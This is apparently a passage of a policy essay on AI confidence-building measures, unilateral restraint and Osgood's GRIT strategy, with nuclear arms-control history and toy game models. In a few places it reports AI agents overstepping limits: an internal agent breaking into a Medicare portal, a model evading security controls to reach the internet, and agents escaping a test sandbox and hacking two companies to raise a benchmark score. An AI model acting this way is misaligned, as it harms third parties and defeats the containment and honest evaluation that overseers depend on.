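- watermarks and other marks of where content came from
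- joint testing and crisis exercises
- sharing datasets and evaluations

They argue that rivals could do this mainly because research on making models safe is separate from research on making them more capable, so a company can share one and keep the other private. This is only partly true. A test of whether a model can help to build a weapon also measures what it knows about weapons, and the training that taught chatbots to refuse harmful requests also made them better at following ordinary ones. The named authors also all worked for Western companies, universities and think tanks, and a Chinese ministry may take a quite different view of measures that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft find acceptable among themselves.

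Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that states give notice of military hardware that uses AI, along with budgets and doctrine, but not of the software itself. He bases this on what rivals have accepted in cyber security. OSCE states agreed on sixteen voluntary measures between 2013 and 2016, including exchanges of information on doctrine, but states that distrust each other are much less likely to let outsiders watch their cyber exercises. He also reasons that if a neighbour sends an autonomous drone to the border, a government cares more about why it is there than about how well its software works.

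In Lonergan's view, the United States and China both regard AI as central to their rivalry, but both also worry about its effect on decisions to use nuclear weapons. A 2021 Chinese position paper warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation", which is the problem confidence-building measures address. The dialogue and incident channel would not change the balance of AI power, so neither side would have to give up a lead to take part. But Lonergan also notes that China sees AI as a risk to regime and party security. When Beijing proposes to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", it may mean political speech that an American government could not agree to suppress. Talks about accidents and military warning systems avoid that disagreement.

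### What a rival would learn

Developers often publish a system card with a new model, describing what it can do, how they tested it and where it fails. A rival government can learn from the card which dangers the developer looked for. If the model is on sale or free to download, the rival can also check the claims, as American and British testers did with Chinese models this year, so an outright lie is risky, but leaving something out is much easier. A company loses little by publishing a card, but an army would be telling its enemy how to defeat its weapons, which is why Miotto does not expect rivals to do it. System cards also tend to cover products, while a rival government is likely to worry most about the systems that nobody outside has seen. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal, for example, was internal, so a card for a public model would not have described it.

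Joint red teaming and table-top exercises would give each side a better view of the other's methods. In red teaming, testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and in a table-top exercise, officials play through an imaginary crisis. A host could cheat at red teaming by supplying a weaker model than its best, and if it supplied a good one, the visitors' hackers could exploit any weakness they found. Washington and Beijing could avoid both problems by testing a model that anyone can download. They would learn nothing about each other's secrets, but they might agree on how to measure a dangerous ability, which they would need to do before agreeing on what to report.

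Table-top exercises reveal more about how officials act than about their country's technology. American officials might learn, for instance, how long their Chinese counterparts need to answer an alert. Players can hide their real plans, and a single game is weak evidence of what either government would do. But they have a reason to be frank about their procedures, because a rival that misjudges how long they take to respond is a danger to them too.

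Advance notice of large training runs would most closely imitate the European rules on military exercises. A government would tell its rival when a developer planned to train a model above a certain size, and give the expected dates and purpose. The rival would have time to prepare and, if notice became routine, reason to be suspicious of any large run it had not been told about. But a developer could divide the work into smaller runs, much as NATO accused Russia of dividing its exercises, and these would be harder for outsiders to detect than tanks. Notice would also reveal commercial plans to competitors, and if it included the location, it would help a government that wanted to carry out the kind of sabotage involved in MAIM. Because President Trump revoked the order that made companies report such runs, the US government would first need a reliable way to learn of them.

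A training notice can also be less reassuring than an exercise notice. A neighbour who is told that 20,000 troops are on exercise, and then sees them go home, knows that they were not invading. But a government that learns its rival is training a much stronger model has its fear confirmed. Notice could still calm a government that imagines secret projects larger than the real ones, as Americans overestimated the Soviet missile force in the late 1950s, but notice alone will not help if the government's fear is of the real project.

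### Is there an equivalent of massing troops?

Advance notice of military exercises is useful because an invasion needs a large force, which takes weeks to assemble and is visible to neighbours. Exercises are also infrequent enough for governments to announce each one. An equivalent warning in AI would have to come before the danger, be visible to the rival and be unusual enough to be informative.

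| Possible warning | Can a rival see it? | How often is it harmless? |
|---|---|---|
| A new data centre | Yes, often years ahead | Nearly always |
| A large training run | Rarely | Usually, as far as the developer knows |
| Chips moved from serving customers to internal research | In part, through shortages and prices | Often |
| A company or laboratory stops publishing | Yes | Often |
| Autonomous weapons sent to a border | Usually | Often, and the army can announce it |

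Data centres are a poor basis for confidence-building measures because they are too common and appear too early. Companies build them to serve customers, and the same building can later train a dangerous model without looking any different. The training run is closer to the danger, but only the developer, or an evaluator working inside the building, can see its most important features.

A large shift of chips away from paying customers might be a better warning. A company that expected AI research to bring it a decisive lead would have a reason to stop selling computing time and use it all itself, and its customers would notice. But a shortage or a botched product launch could also disrupt service, and outsiders could find it hard to tell the causes apart. A state project with its own chips would not give this warning, because it would have no customers.

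In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. His inference was sound because physicists had published freely until then. If AI companies regularly published system cards and safety reports, a sudden stop could similarly suggest a secret project. But companies already withhold research for commercial reasons, so a rival would see many gaps in publication that had nothing to do with a secret project.

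None of these signs would reliably reveal a coming accident. Confidence-building measures show intentions, and a developer can lose control of a model without intending to. It could give honest notice of a training run that it wrongly believes is safe. In that case, it would be more useful for a rival to know how the developer tests its models and what would make it stop. The rival can learn this from documentation and joint exercises, but not from the date of a run.

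The European method transfers best to AI on the battlefield. Armies have to move drones, ships and vehicles to where they will use them, so a government can announce an exercise with autonomous craft and invite observers. Even there, the method may give less warning, because a software update could let drones that needed human pilots fly without them a week after observers had counted them. Horowitz and Scharre thought that governments could find it harder to judge each other's strength as military power came to depend more on software, though they added that AI used for intelligence might make it easier.

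## Unilateral restraint and how to make it believable

Unilateral restraint is more demanding for a government than advance notice, because it means holding back a weapon, a test or a stage of development without a prior agreement that the rival will do the same. A government might do this because the weapon may not be worth having whatever the rival does, because restraint may reassure a rival frightened enough to attack, or because it may encourage the rival to hold back too.

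These reasons for restraint depend on the rival in different ways. A country that scraps a useless weapon needs no response from its rival. A country that wants to reassure its rival needs to be believed, but it can succeed even if the rival keeps arming. A country that hopes its rival will copy its restraint can be fully believed and still fail, because a rival that feels safe may see no reason to stop arming.

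Schelling's *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* is relevant here mainly for its suggestion that rivals might match each other's conduct instead of signing a treaty. One side has to go first, but it can change course if its rival does not respond.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. It had just finished a large series of tests and the United States was about to begin one, so American officials dismissed the announcement as propaganda and went ahead. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban were due to open in Geneva. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union hurried to test before the deadline. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November, and then all three stopped.

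The United States and the Soviet Union halted nuclear tests without signing an agreement. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but promised to give notice first. Khrushchev said the Soviet Union would not test unless the Western powers did. The halt lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during the Berlin crisis. By early November it had carried out more than fifty tests, including the largest human-made explosion ever. Soviet engineers must have started preparing while the diplomats were still negotiating. The United States tested underground within about two weeks, but was not ready to begin a full series of atmospheric tests until April 1962.

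The moratorium shows that bitter rivals can keep to an unwritten limit for years if a breach, such as a large explosion in the atmosphere, is easy to notice. But the two sides may not have given up much, because both had just finished testing and had results to study. The moratorium also restrained only testing, so the side that prepared in secret gained several months on the other. An AI company could similarly stop training models, keep buying chips and collecting data, and then resume from a stronger position.

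### Nixon and biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence. His advisers had concluded that the weapons had little military value because they acted slowly and depended on the weather, and because the United States could already deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Poorer countries might also learn from an American programme how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Nixon therefore had good reason to act whatever Moscow did, and he did not make the decision conditional on a Soviet response.

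The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975, but it had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its own programme, partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but in 1992 President Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible.

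Nixon's decision is good evidence that a country can safely give up a weapon it does not need. American security did not obviously suffer, even though the Soviet Union did the opposite. The decision probably also helped bring about a treaty that most states have since joined. But the decision is poor evidence that restraint reassures an adversary. Ken Alibek, who helped run Biopreparat before he emigrated, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed that American work was continuing in secret. The United States had destroyed its stocks, but this could not prove that it had no hidden laboratory.

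### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that an insincere party would not imitate, because it would lose more than it gained. Suppose a sincere government gains 10 if its rival believes it, and an insincere one gains 5. A gesture that sets either government back by 7 separates them, because only the sincere one comes out ahead. The Soviet announcement of March 1958 was not a costly signal, since any government that had just finished testing could have made it with little to lose.

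In 1997, James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal, tying hands and sunk costs, and the political scientist Kai Quek later described two more.

| Kind of signal | When the cost falls | Does it depend on later conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, only a side that breaks its word pays |
| Sunk cost | Now | No |
| Instalment cost | Later | No |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, the side can recover some of it |

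A public promise ties a government's hands if voters or allies would punish it for breaking its word. Mobilising troops is a sunk cost, because the government has spent the money whether or not it fights. Maintaining a military base abroad is an instalment cost, which the government pays over time. Quek's example of a reducible cost is a bomb shelter, which is expensive to build but recovers part of its cost if war comes. All these examples show a willingness to fight. A government that wants to show restraint needs costs that it recovers by keeping the peace.

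### Reassurance from a much stronger country

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this theory to a United States whose AI might one day let it "trample" other countries, meaning threaten their survival. An adversary that feared this might start a war to prevent it. The paper uses "restraint" to mean convincing adversaries that the United States would leave them alone even if it could trample them. This does not require the United States to build weaker AI.

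They identify two difficulties. The power-shift problem is that a promise must still bind a country after it has become far stronger, when penalties that look large today may seem trivial. The type-shift problem is that a government's aims can change, because new leaders may take office or the same leaders may become more ambitious once domination is within reach.

Their formal model shows why spending money alone would not reassure anyone. In an example with invented numbers, a preventive war would cost each side 10. An aggressive United States would gain 50 from dominating its rival, while a restrained one would gain nothing. The restrained government would pay up to 10 now to avoid the war. The aggressive one would pay up to 60, because it would avoid the war and keep its chance to gain the 50. An aggressive government would therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would, so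 paying it, whether at once or in instalments, does not reveal which type of government is paying.

If the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 50, both kinds of government would make the promise and keep it. The rival would be safe without knowing which kind it faced. Damage to reputation is unlikely to be that large a penalty. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other governments lose much of their power to punish a country that has outgrown them.

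A deposit could impose a larger penalty. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States might keep a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control, use them remotely, and forfeit them if it attacked. But a deposit large enough to matter might be politically impossible, and an aggressive United States might take the chips back by force. If it could reclaim them on a fixed date, it could wait until then to attack.

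Suppose that a rival would lose 10 units from a preventive war and 100 from an American attack. Even if the rival is certain that today's American leaders are restrained, it does better to fight once it sees more than a 10 percent chance of a type shift, in which they or their successors turn aggressive. If it could stop the American project by sabotage, as in the MAIM scenario, and lose only 2 units, the threshold would fall to 2 percent.

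Governments can make such changes less likely, or at least more visible. The paper's suggestions include:

- giving Congress more say over a first strike
- limiting the secrecy of weapons programmes that use AI
- appointing officials with a record of restraint
- writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave

Some of these steps could backfire. A new rule about AI-derived weapons might lead an adversary to conclude that such weapons are close.

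A foreclosure guarantee would go further and make trampling difficult or impossible. The United States could build AI that lacks the necessary abilities, or that has them but refuses to use them even when the government asks. Nobody yet knows how to make a model refuse reliably. The rival would also have to be sure that no secret system existed, something the Soviet Union could not believe about American laboratories. A permitted model might still invent something the military could use, or help build a successor without the guarantee. Developers could try to make each model pass its guarantee on to the next, but that would make the models' goals harder to change, and developers may need to change them to correct a dangerous mistake.

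The paper also considers weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks, but either side might try to deceive the sensors that detect the attack. A missile that disables itself over certain territory is easier to trust, because it only has to determine its location.

Reassurance is easier if the rival is unsure whether the United States will gain the power to trample it. In the same example, a rival that is sure this will happen will fight if it sees more than a 10 percent chance of American aggression. If the rival instead sees a 50 percent chance that such power is possible, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it if it is, the danger is only a quarter as large, and the rival will wait as long as the chance of aggression is below 40 percent. Measures that lower its suspicion from 50 to 35 percent would be useless in the first case but would prevent a war in the second.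 If the rival expects to catch up eventually, the promise also only has to last until then.

This is the most persuasive part of the paper, but it also means that reassurance gets harder as AI improves, because the rival has less reason to doubt the technology. A government's early promise is more likely to be enough at the time, but it then has to last through more changes in power and leadership.

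### Anthropic's promise to pause

AI companies hold back mainly in the hope that others will imitate them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says that when new employees joined because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible for practices that attract staff and cost little, but a pause is much more expensive to copy.

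The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards as models gained more dangerous abilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. The October 2024 version kept the promise to pause but replaced fixed tests with a more general argument that a model was still far enough from the danger threshold. It also allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

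Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. In April the company clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought it appropriate.

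In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and was still current in early December, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could, for example, replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost. If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will delay until it is at least as careful as they are.

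The change is an example of the type-shift problem even though Amodei ran the company throughout. It also shows how loosely a public promise can tie a company's hands if its own board can rewrite the promise. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one contributor recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now regard all such company commitments as worthless, so one company's broken promise can make other companies' promises less believable.

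Other developers have made conditional promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu AI, agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company sets for itself. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind's framework of that year makes its measures depend partly on whether others adopt similar ones. OpenAI's 2018 charter makes a more unusual promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and help it if the project has compatible values and comes close to building AGI first.

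### The delays of 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and might wait longer if its safety and security work had not progressed enough by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to that work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the training delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him describing earlier delays to the release and internal use of other models.

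The lost weeks are a sunk cost, and the staff who stay on safety work are an instalment cost. Both would normally suggest sincerity, but Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have been reacting to something else, including rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking. If they were rewarding the delay, it was weak evidence of sincerity, because a company that cared only about its share price would have done the same. Such a reward would also encourage competitors to pause.

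*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model evaded security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Two leading competitors therefore slowed down within three months of each other. OpenAI was responding to its own failure, and neither company made its delay conditional on the other's, so this only loosely resembles the matched conduct that Schelling described.

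### Does holding back help the less careful?

Anthropic argues that if one company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That company would fall behind and lose its ability to study the most advanced models and influence policy. The world could end up more dangerous than if the company had continued.

Whether a lone pause reduces risk depends on how competitors respond. Suppose that a careful company and a careless one are equally likely to build a powerful system first, and that the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent if the careful company wins and 5 percent if the careless one does. The overall risk is 3 percent. If the careful company pauses and the careless one's chance of winning rises to 80 percent, the overall risk becomes 4.2 percent. But if the careless company feels less pressure and does more testing, so that its risk falls to 3 percent,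 the overall risk is only 2.6 percent. The pause lowers the overall risk if the careless company's risk falls below 3.5 percent. Someone who thinks competitors will race equally hard whatever happens should oppose a lone pause, while someone who thinks they are mostly racing against the leader has reason to support it. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field, which gives some support to the second view.

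The length of the pause also matters. If Chinese models are seven to nine months behind, a six-week delay by one American company will not give China the lead, though an American competitor might overtake the company. An indefinite halt would be much riskier, depending on how quickly followers catch up. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for a foreign policy of restraint under which a gap with a rival matters only if it is large enough to undermine American security. By that standard, losing a few weeks would be tolerable. This argument is less persuasive to someone who expects a small lead to grow rapidly and become permanent.

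Every developer can make the same argument about its competitors, so the argument could keep them all racing even if they would all prefer to stop. Conditional promises are meant to solve this, but Anthropic's leave a large gap. Neither of its conditions for delay applies if several companies are close to building highly capable models and some of them are careless, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The condition that every competitor must be careful is also hard to meet. If there were five such competitors and Anthropic were 90 percent sure that each was careful, independently of the others, it could be only 59 percent sure that all five were.

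Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argue that the two countries have the most to gain from a truce when the race is close. Each then has a serious chance of losing, and if both dread being dominated more than they want to dominate, both should prefer to call the race off. This argument supports a joint stop but gives neither side a reason to stop alone. But a company in a close race could make an offer like Eisenhower's in 1958, to halt for a fixed period and resume if its competitors kept going. Training runs are much harder to detect than nuclear tests in the atmosphere, so the company would also need a way to find out whether its competitors had stopped.

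## Reciprocal tension reduction

An offer to halt for a fixed period gives a rival one chance to respond, and a suspicious rival may treat it as a trick. To make conciliation harder to dismiss in this way, Charles Osgood proposed in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) that one government take a series of small conciliatory steps, explain them beforehand, and keep going for some time even if the other side ignored them. He called the method GRIT, short for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, and described it as an arms race in reverse.

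### Osgood's rules

Osgood started from psychology. He thought that in a long rivalry, each side sees its own missiles as defensive and the other's as proof of bad intentions, so it dismisses a friendly act as propaganda or weakness. Friendly acts are harder to dismiss when a government says what it will do and then repeatedly does it. In a passage quoted by Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), he compared GRIT to courtship rather than marriage, because each side makes its own moves while watching the other's.

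| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| Start small, and take larger risks only as the rival responds | A wrong guess about the rival costs little |
| Announce each step publicly beforehand, as part of a declared policy | The rival is less likely to see an accident or a sign of weakness |
| Carry out each step on schedule | Each kept promise makes the next one more believable |
| Choose steps that the rival can check | The rival does not have to rely on anyone's word |
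| Invite a response, but do not demand one | A demand would turn the gesture into a bargain or a threat |
| Continue for a considerable time without a response | A suspicious government needs time to notice and change course |
| Vary the steps, for example among arms, science, trade and law | The rival has several ways to respond, and no single area becomes weak |
| Keep each step secret until its announcement | The rival cannot prepare to exploit it |
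| Keep the power to retaliate | A rival that attacks gains nothing decisive |

A government can keep a step secret until it announces it and still follow a schedule, because the step has a fixed date from then on. Osgood also insisted on sincerity, because he expected both allies and enemies to recognize a false gesture.

The first side still resists aggression while it persists with the series. If the rival moves troops into an area that the first side has just left, the first side pushes back there, restores the earlier position and continues the series elsewhere. Sarah Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear nonproliferation, notes that when Osgood restated the method in 1980, he put much more emphasis on protecting the side that goes first.

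### Tit-for-tat and a single mistake

GRIT resembles tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat won two computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980, but it copes badly with mistakes. Suppose A and B both play it and A races once by accident. In the next round B races, while A copies B's earlier restraint. They then swap roles every round until another mistake either restores cooperation or sets both of them racing.

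Suppose that each player does the opposite of what it intended in 1 percent of its moves, and let *c* be the share of moves in which a player holds back in the long run. A player holds back if the other did so last time and it makes no mistake, or if the other raced and it does make one:

*c* = 0.99*c* + 0.01(1 − *c*)

This gives 0.02*c* = 0.01, so *c* is one-half. Each player holds back only half the time, and both hold back together in only a quarter of rounds. With a lower error rate, the players take longer to reach the same long-run result.

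Now suppose that each player forgives a third of the other's defections. After a defection, a player holds back with a probability of about 0.337. This is the sum of the probability that it forgives and makes no mistake (1/3 × 0.99 = 0.33) and the probability that it means to retaliate but makes a mistake (2/3 × 0.01 ≈ 0.007).

*c* = 0.99*c* + 0.337(1 − *c*)

This gives 0.347*c* = 0.337, so *c* is about 0.97. Each mistake now provokes an average of two retaliatory moves before one side forgives, so a 1 percent error rate leads to a defection rate of about 3 percent.

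A rival can also exploit forgiveness. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, a rival that always races gets 4 in the one-third of rounds when the other player forgives and 2 in the rest, an average of 2.67. This is less than the 3 it would get from joint restraint, so exploitation is worthwhile only if the other player forgives more than half of all defections.

GRIT's persistence resembles forgiveness because both prevent one bad response from starting a feud. But GRIT is meant for rivals who are already racing, and two players who start by racing and then copy each other's last move will keep racing. If A holds back once and then returns to copying, B holds back a round later, when A is racing again, and they alternate. If A holds back twice in a row, B's first restrained move coincides with A's second, and both hold back from then on. This is the simplest argument for continuing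 to hold back before the rival reciprocates.

A government using GRIT also explains its policy beforehand, whereas a forgiving player overlooks a defection without saying so. The government tolerates silence from its rival for a while but resists an attack, while tit-for-tat treats both as defections. Players in the model can only race or hold back, but a government can start with a step so small that it hardly matters if the rival exploits it.

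### Laboratory evidence

In 1968 the psychologists Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick tested Osgood's idea on students who played a repeated arms-race game in which they could turn missiles into factories. Some students faced a programmed opponent that matched their level of disarmament, while others faced a conciliatory one that disarmed slightly more than they had. In some versions the opponent also honestly announced its intentions. Students cooperated more with both programs than with each other in ordinary play, and the conciliatory program did best when it announced its moves. Since plain matching also worked, the experiment supports consistent reciprocity more clearly than it supports Osgood's additional rules.

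In a 1978 review in *Psychological Bulletin*, Svenn Lindskold compared ten points of the GRIT proposal with laboratory research and found most of them supported. Announcements helped if the player then kept to them, and people trusted a conciliatory player more if that player had the power to punish. But the subjects were mostly students playing for small stakes, often against a program with no incentive to cheat, and they did not have to persuade generals or voters.

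### Kennedy in 1963

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) that something like GRIT had already worked. In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, Kennedy asked Americans to reconsider their attitude to the Soviet Union and announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did the same. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and five days later Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would stop producing strategic bombers. The two governments signed the hotline agreement on 20 June and the test ban treaty in August. In October Kennedy approved the sale of American wheat to the Soviet Union.

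The process then slowed, and Etzioni thought its success had made Washington uneasy. The Soviet Union had begun to make offers of its own, which the administration had not planned for. West Germany objected, an election year was approaching, and officials worried that hopes were rising too high.

Much of this might have happened without the speech. Soviet negotiators had accepted the idea of a hotline in April, and two days before Kennedy spoke, Khrushchev had agreed to receive test-ban negotiators in Moscow. The Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both leaders, and Moscow's worsening quarrel with China gave it another reason to improve relations with the West. The gestures also required little sacrifice. The United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests in 1962, and missiles were already replacing bombers in Soviet plans. Even the treaty left both countries free to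 test underground.

It is also doubtful that Kennedy was following Osgood. Bidgood credits him with using GRIT and notes that Kennedy's papers list Osgood's book. But according to Clinton St. Quarterly, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said that he had not heard of GRIT until much later and that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech. A president could apply the method without knowing its name, but he would have to plan a series of steps. The events of 1963 are better evidence that a public gesture can speed up agreement between two governments that are already looking for one.

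### Gorbachev's halt and Bush's withdrawal

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the halt several times and let American scientists from a private organisation set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site. The United States kept testing, with more than twenty tests during the halt, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987.

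American officials said that the Soviet Union had finished its own tests before stopping, that small explosions were hard to detect, and that the United States needed to test to maintain and modernise its weapons. The last reason mattered most, because a government that wanted to keep testing would not stop even if verification improved. Gorbachev did influence the House of Representatives, which voted in August 1986 to cut off money for all but the smallest tests, although it dropped the demand before the Reykjavik summit that October.

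The halt met most of Osgood's conditions. It was public, had a start date, was largely checkable and continued for a long time without a response. But a complete stop was a large first step, and matching it would have required the United States to give up something it valued, so Osgood's defenders can fairly say that Gorbachev did not follow the whole method. Still, the case counts against any claim that enough patience will produce a matching response.

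President George H. W. Bush got a much faster response in 1991. On 27 September he announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles, more than 2,000 in total. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use in battle rather than against distant cities, from surface ships and attack submarines. Bush invited the Soviet Union to take similar steps, and on 5 October Gorbachev promised to do so. Gorbachev also announced another one-year halt in nuclear testing. This time Congress imposed an American halt the following year, and the United States has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since September 1992.

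The withdrawals covered thousands of warheads on each side and took effect faster than a treaty could have. But Bush acted weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, when American officials and the Soviet military both feared that the Soviet government would lose control of its weapons. German reunification had also left the United States with short-range missiles that could hit little except newly friendly countries in eastern Europe. Both governments therefore had reasons to remove the weapons anyway, and Bush's announcement let them do it quickly and together. The arrangement included no inspections, and American officials later doubted that Russia had kept all its promises.

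In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman scored reported events among the United States, the Soviet Union and China from the late 1940s to the 1980s by how friendly or hostile they were, then tested whether one government's actions helped to predict another's. They found that the three powers tended to return cooperation for cooperation, and they found little sign that toughness made a rival more accommodating. Each government also tended to continue its existing policy, so a single gesture had less effect than a sustained initiative.

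This is the best evidence for Osgood's emphasis on persistence, because the cases were not chosen for their success. But most of the events were small acts such as visits, protests and trade deals. The data are therefore stronger evidence for small steps than for large ones, and are of little use for judging a race in which one side expects a lead to be decisive.

### Osgood's place in AI writing

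GRIT is hard to find in work on AI, even though researchers have borrowed heavily from nuclear strategy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes proposals that adapt ideas about stability between rival powers, and a "Chips for Peace" plan that applies non-proliferation to AI by restricting access to hardware. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) traces many proposed measures to earlier plans to control nuclear weapons.

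*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes among its open research questions what AI developers can learn from past confidence-building, what a developer would give up by making various "soft-commitments", and whether a country can build AI in a way that signals non-aggression. Osgood tried to answer much the same questions with GRIT sixty years ago, and researchers could use the experiments and cases from that work.

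GRIT has more direct descendants outside AI. Bidgood recommends it for US-Russia relations, partly because each side can choose its own steps and need not give up the same thing as the other. Toda Peace Institute's *Toward A ‘Reassurance Spiral’ in US-China Relations* proposes ways for Washington and Beijing to reassure each other, in the hope that successive efforts will gradually reduce suspicion.

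### The pacing moves of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that a credible slowdown would require several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos," the company said, according to Quartz (2026). That is reasonable for a long halt to training, but GRIT is meant for the period before rivals can agree on anything so demanding, so it begins with steps small enough that cheating would do little harm.

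On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

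The signatories of the frontier lab employees' open letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces their explanation that companies and countries are both under pressure not to slow down alone. By the evening of 28 July, Mowshowitz reports, about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's AI staff had signed. He found Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, to be the only major developer conspicuously missing. The letter was not an initiative by Osgood's standards, because its signatories asked Washington to prepare for restraint but offered none themselves.

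In September, Amodei promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic would take in embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess both the finished models and how it trained them. Amodei named METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, as a possible source of evaluators and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. He asked governments to require other leading companies to take in evaluators too. The later stages of his plan were coordination among companies in democratic countries and then, as far as possible, with authoritarian governments.

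This pledge comes closest to a first step in GRIT. Amodei announced it publicly before carrying it out, it was modest enough for competitors to copy, and it could make later promises easier to check. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with evaluators. Amodei also noted that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, had recommended similar steps across the industry. This was a response from the government he had addressed, but it did not require competitors to let evaluators into their offices.

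In his second essay, on 30 November, he proposed legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing, including the six-week training delay and the 14-day wait before using a new model in research. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Rojas (2026) explains in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the staff moving to safety work came from the teams that make models more capable. The company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and begun checking the safety of major new algorithms before using them in training, according to 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026) ("Claude has just announced a delay in training its new model, and ChatGPT is also urging everyone to stop racing").

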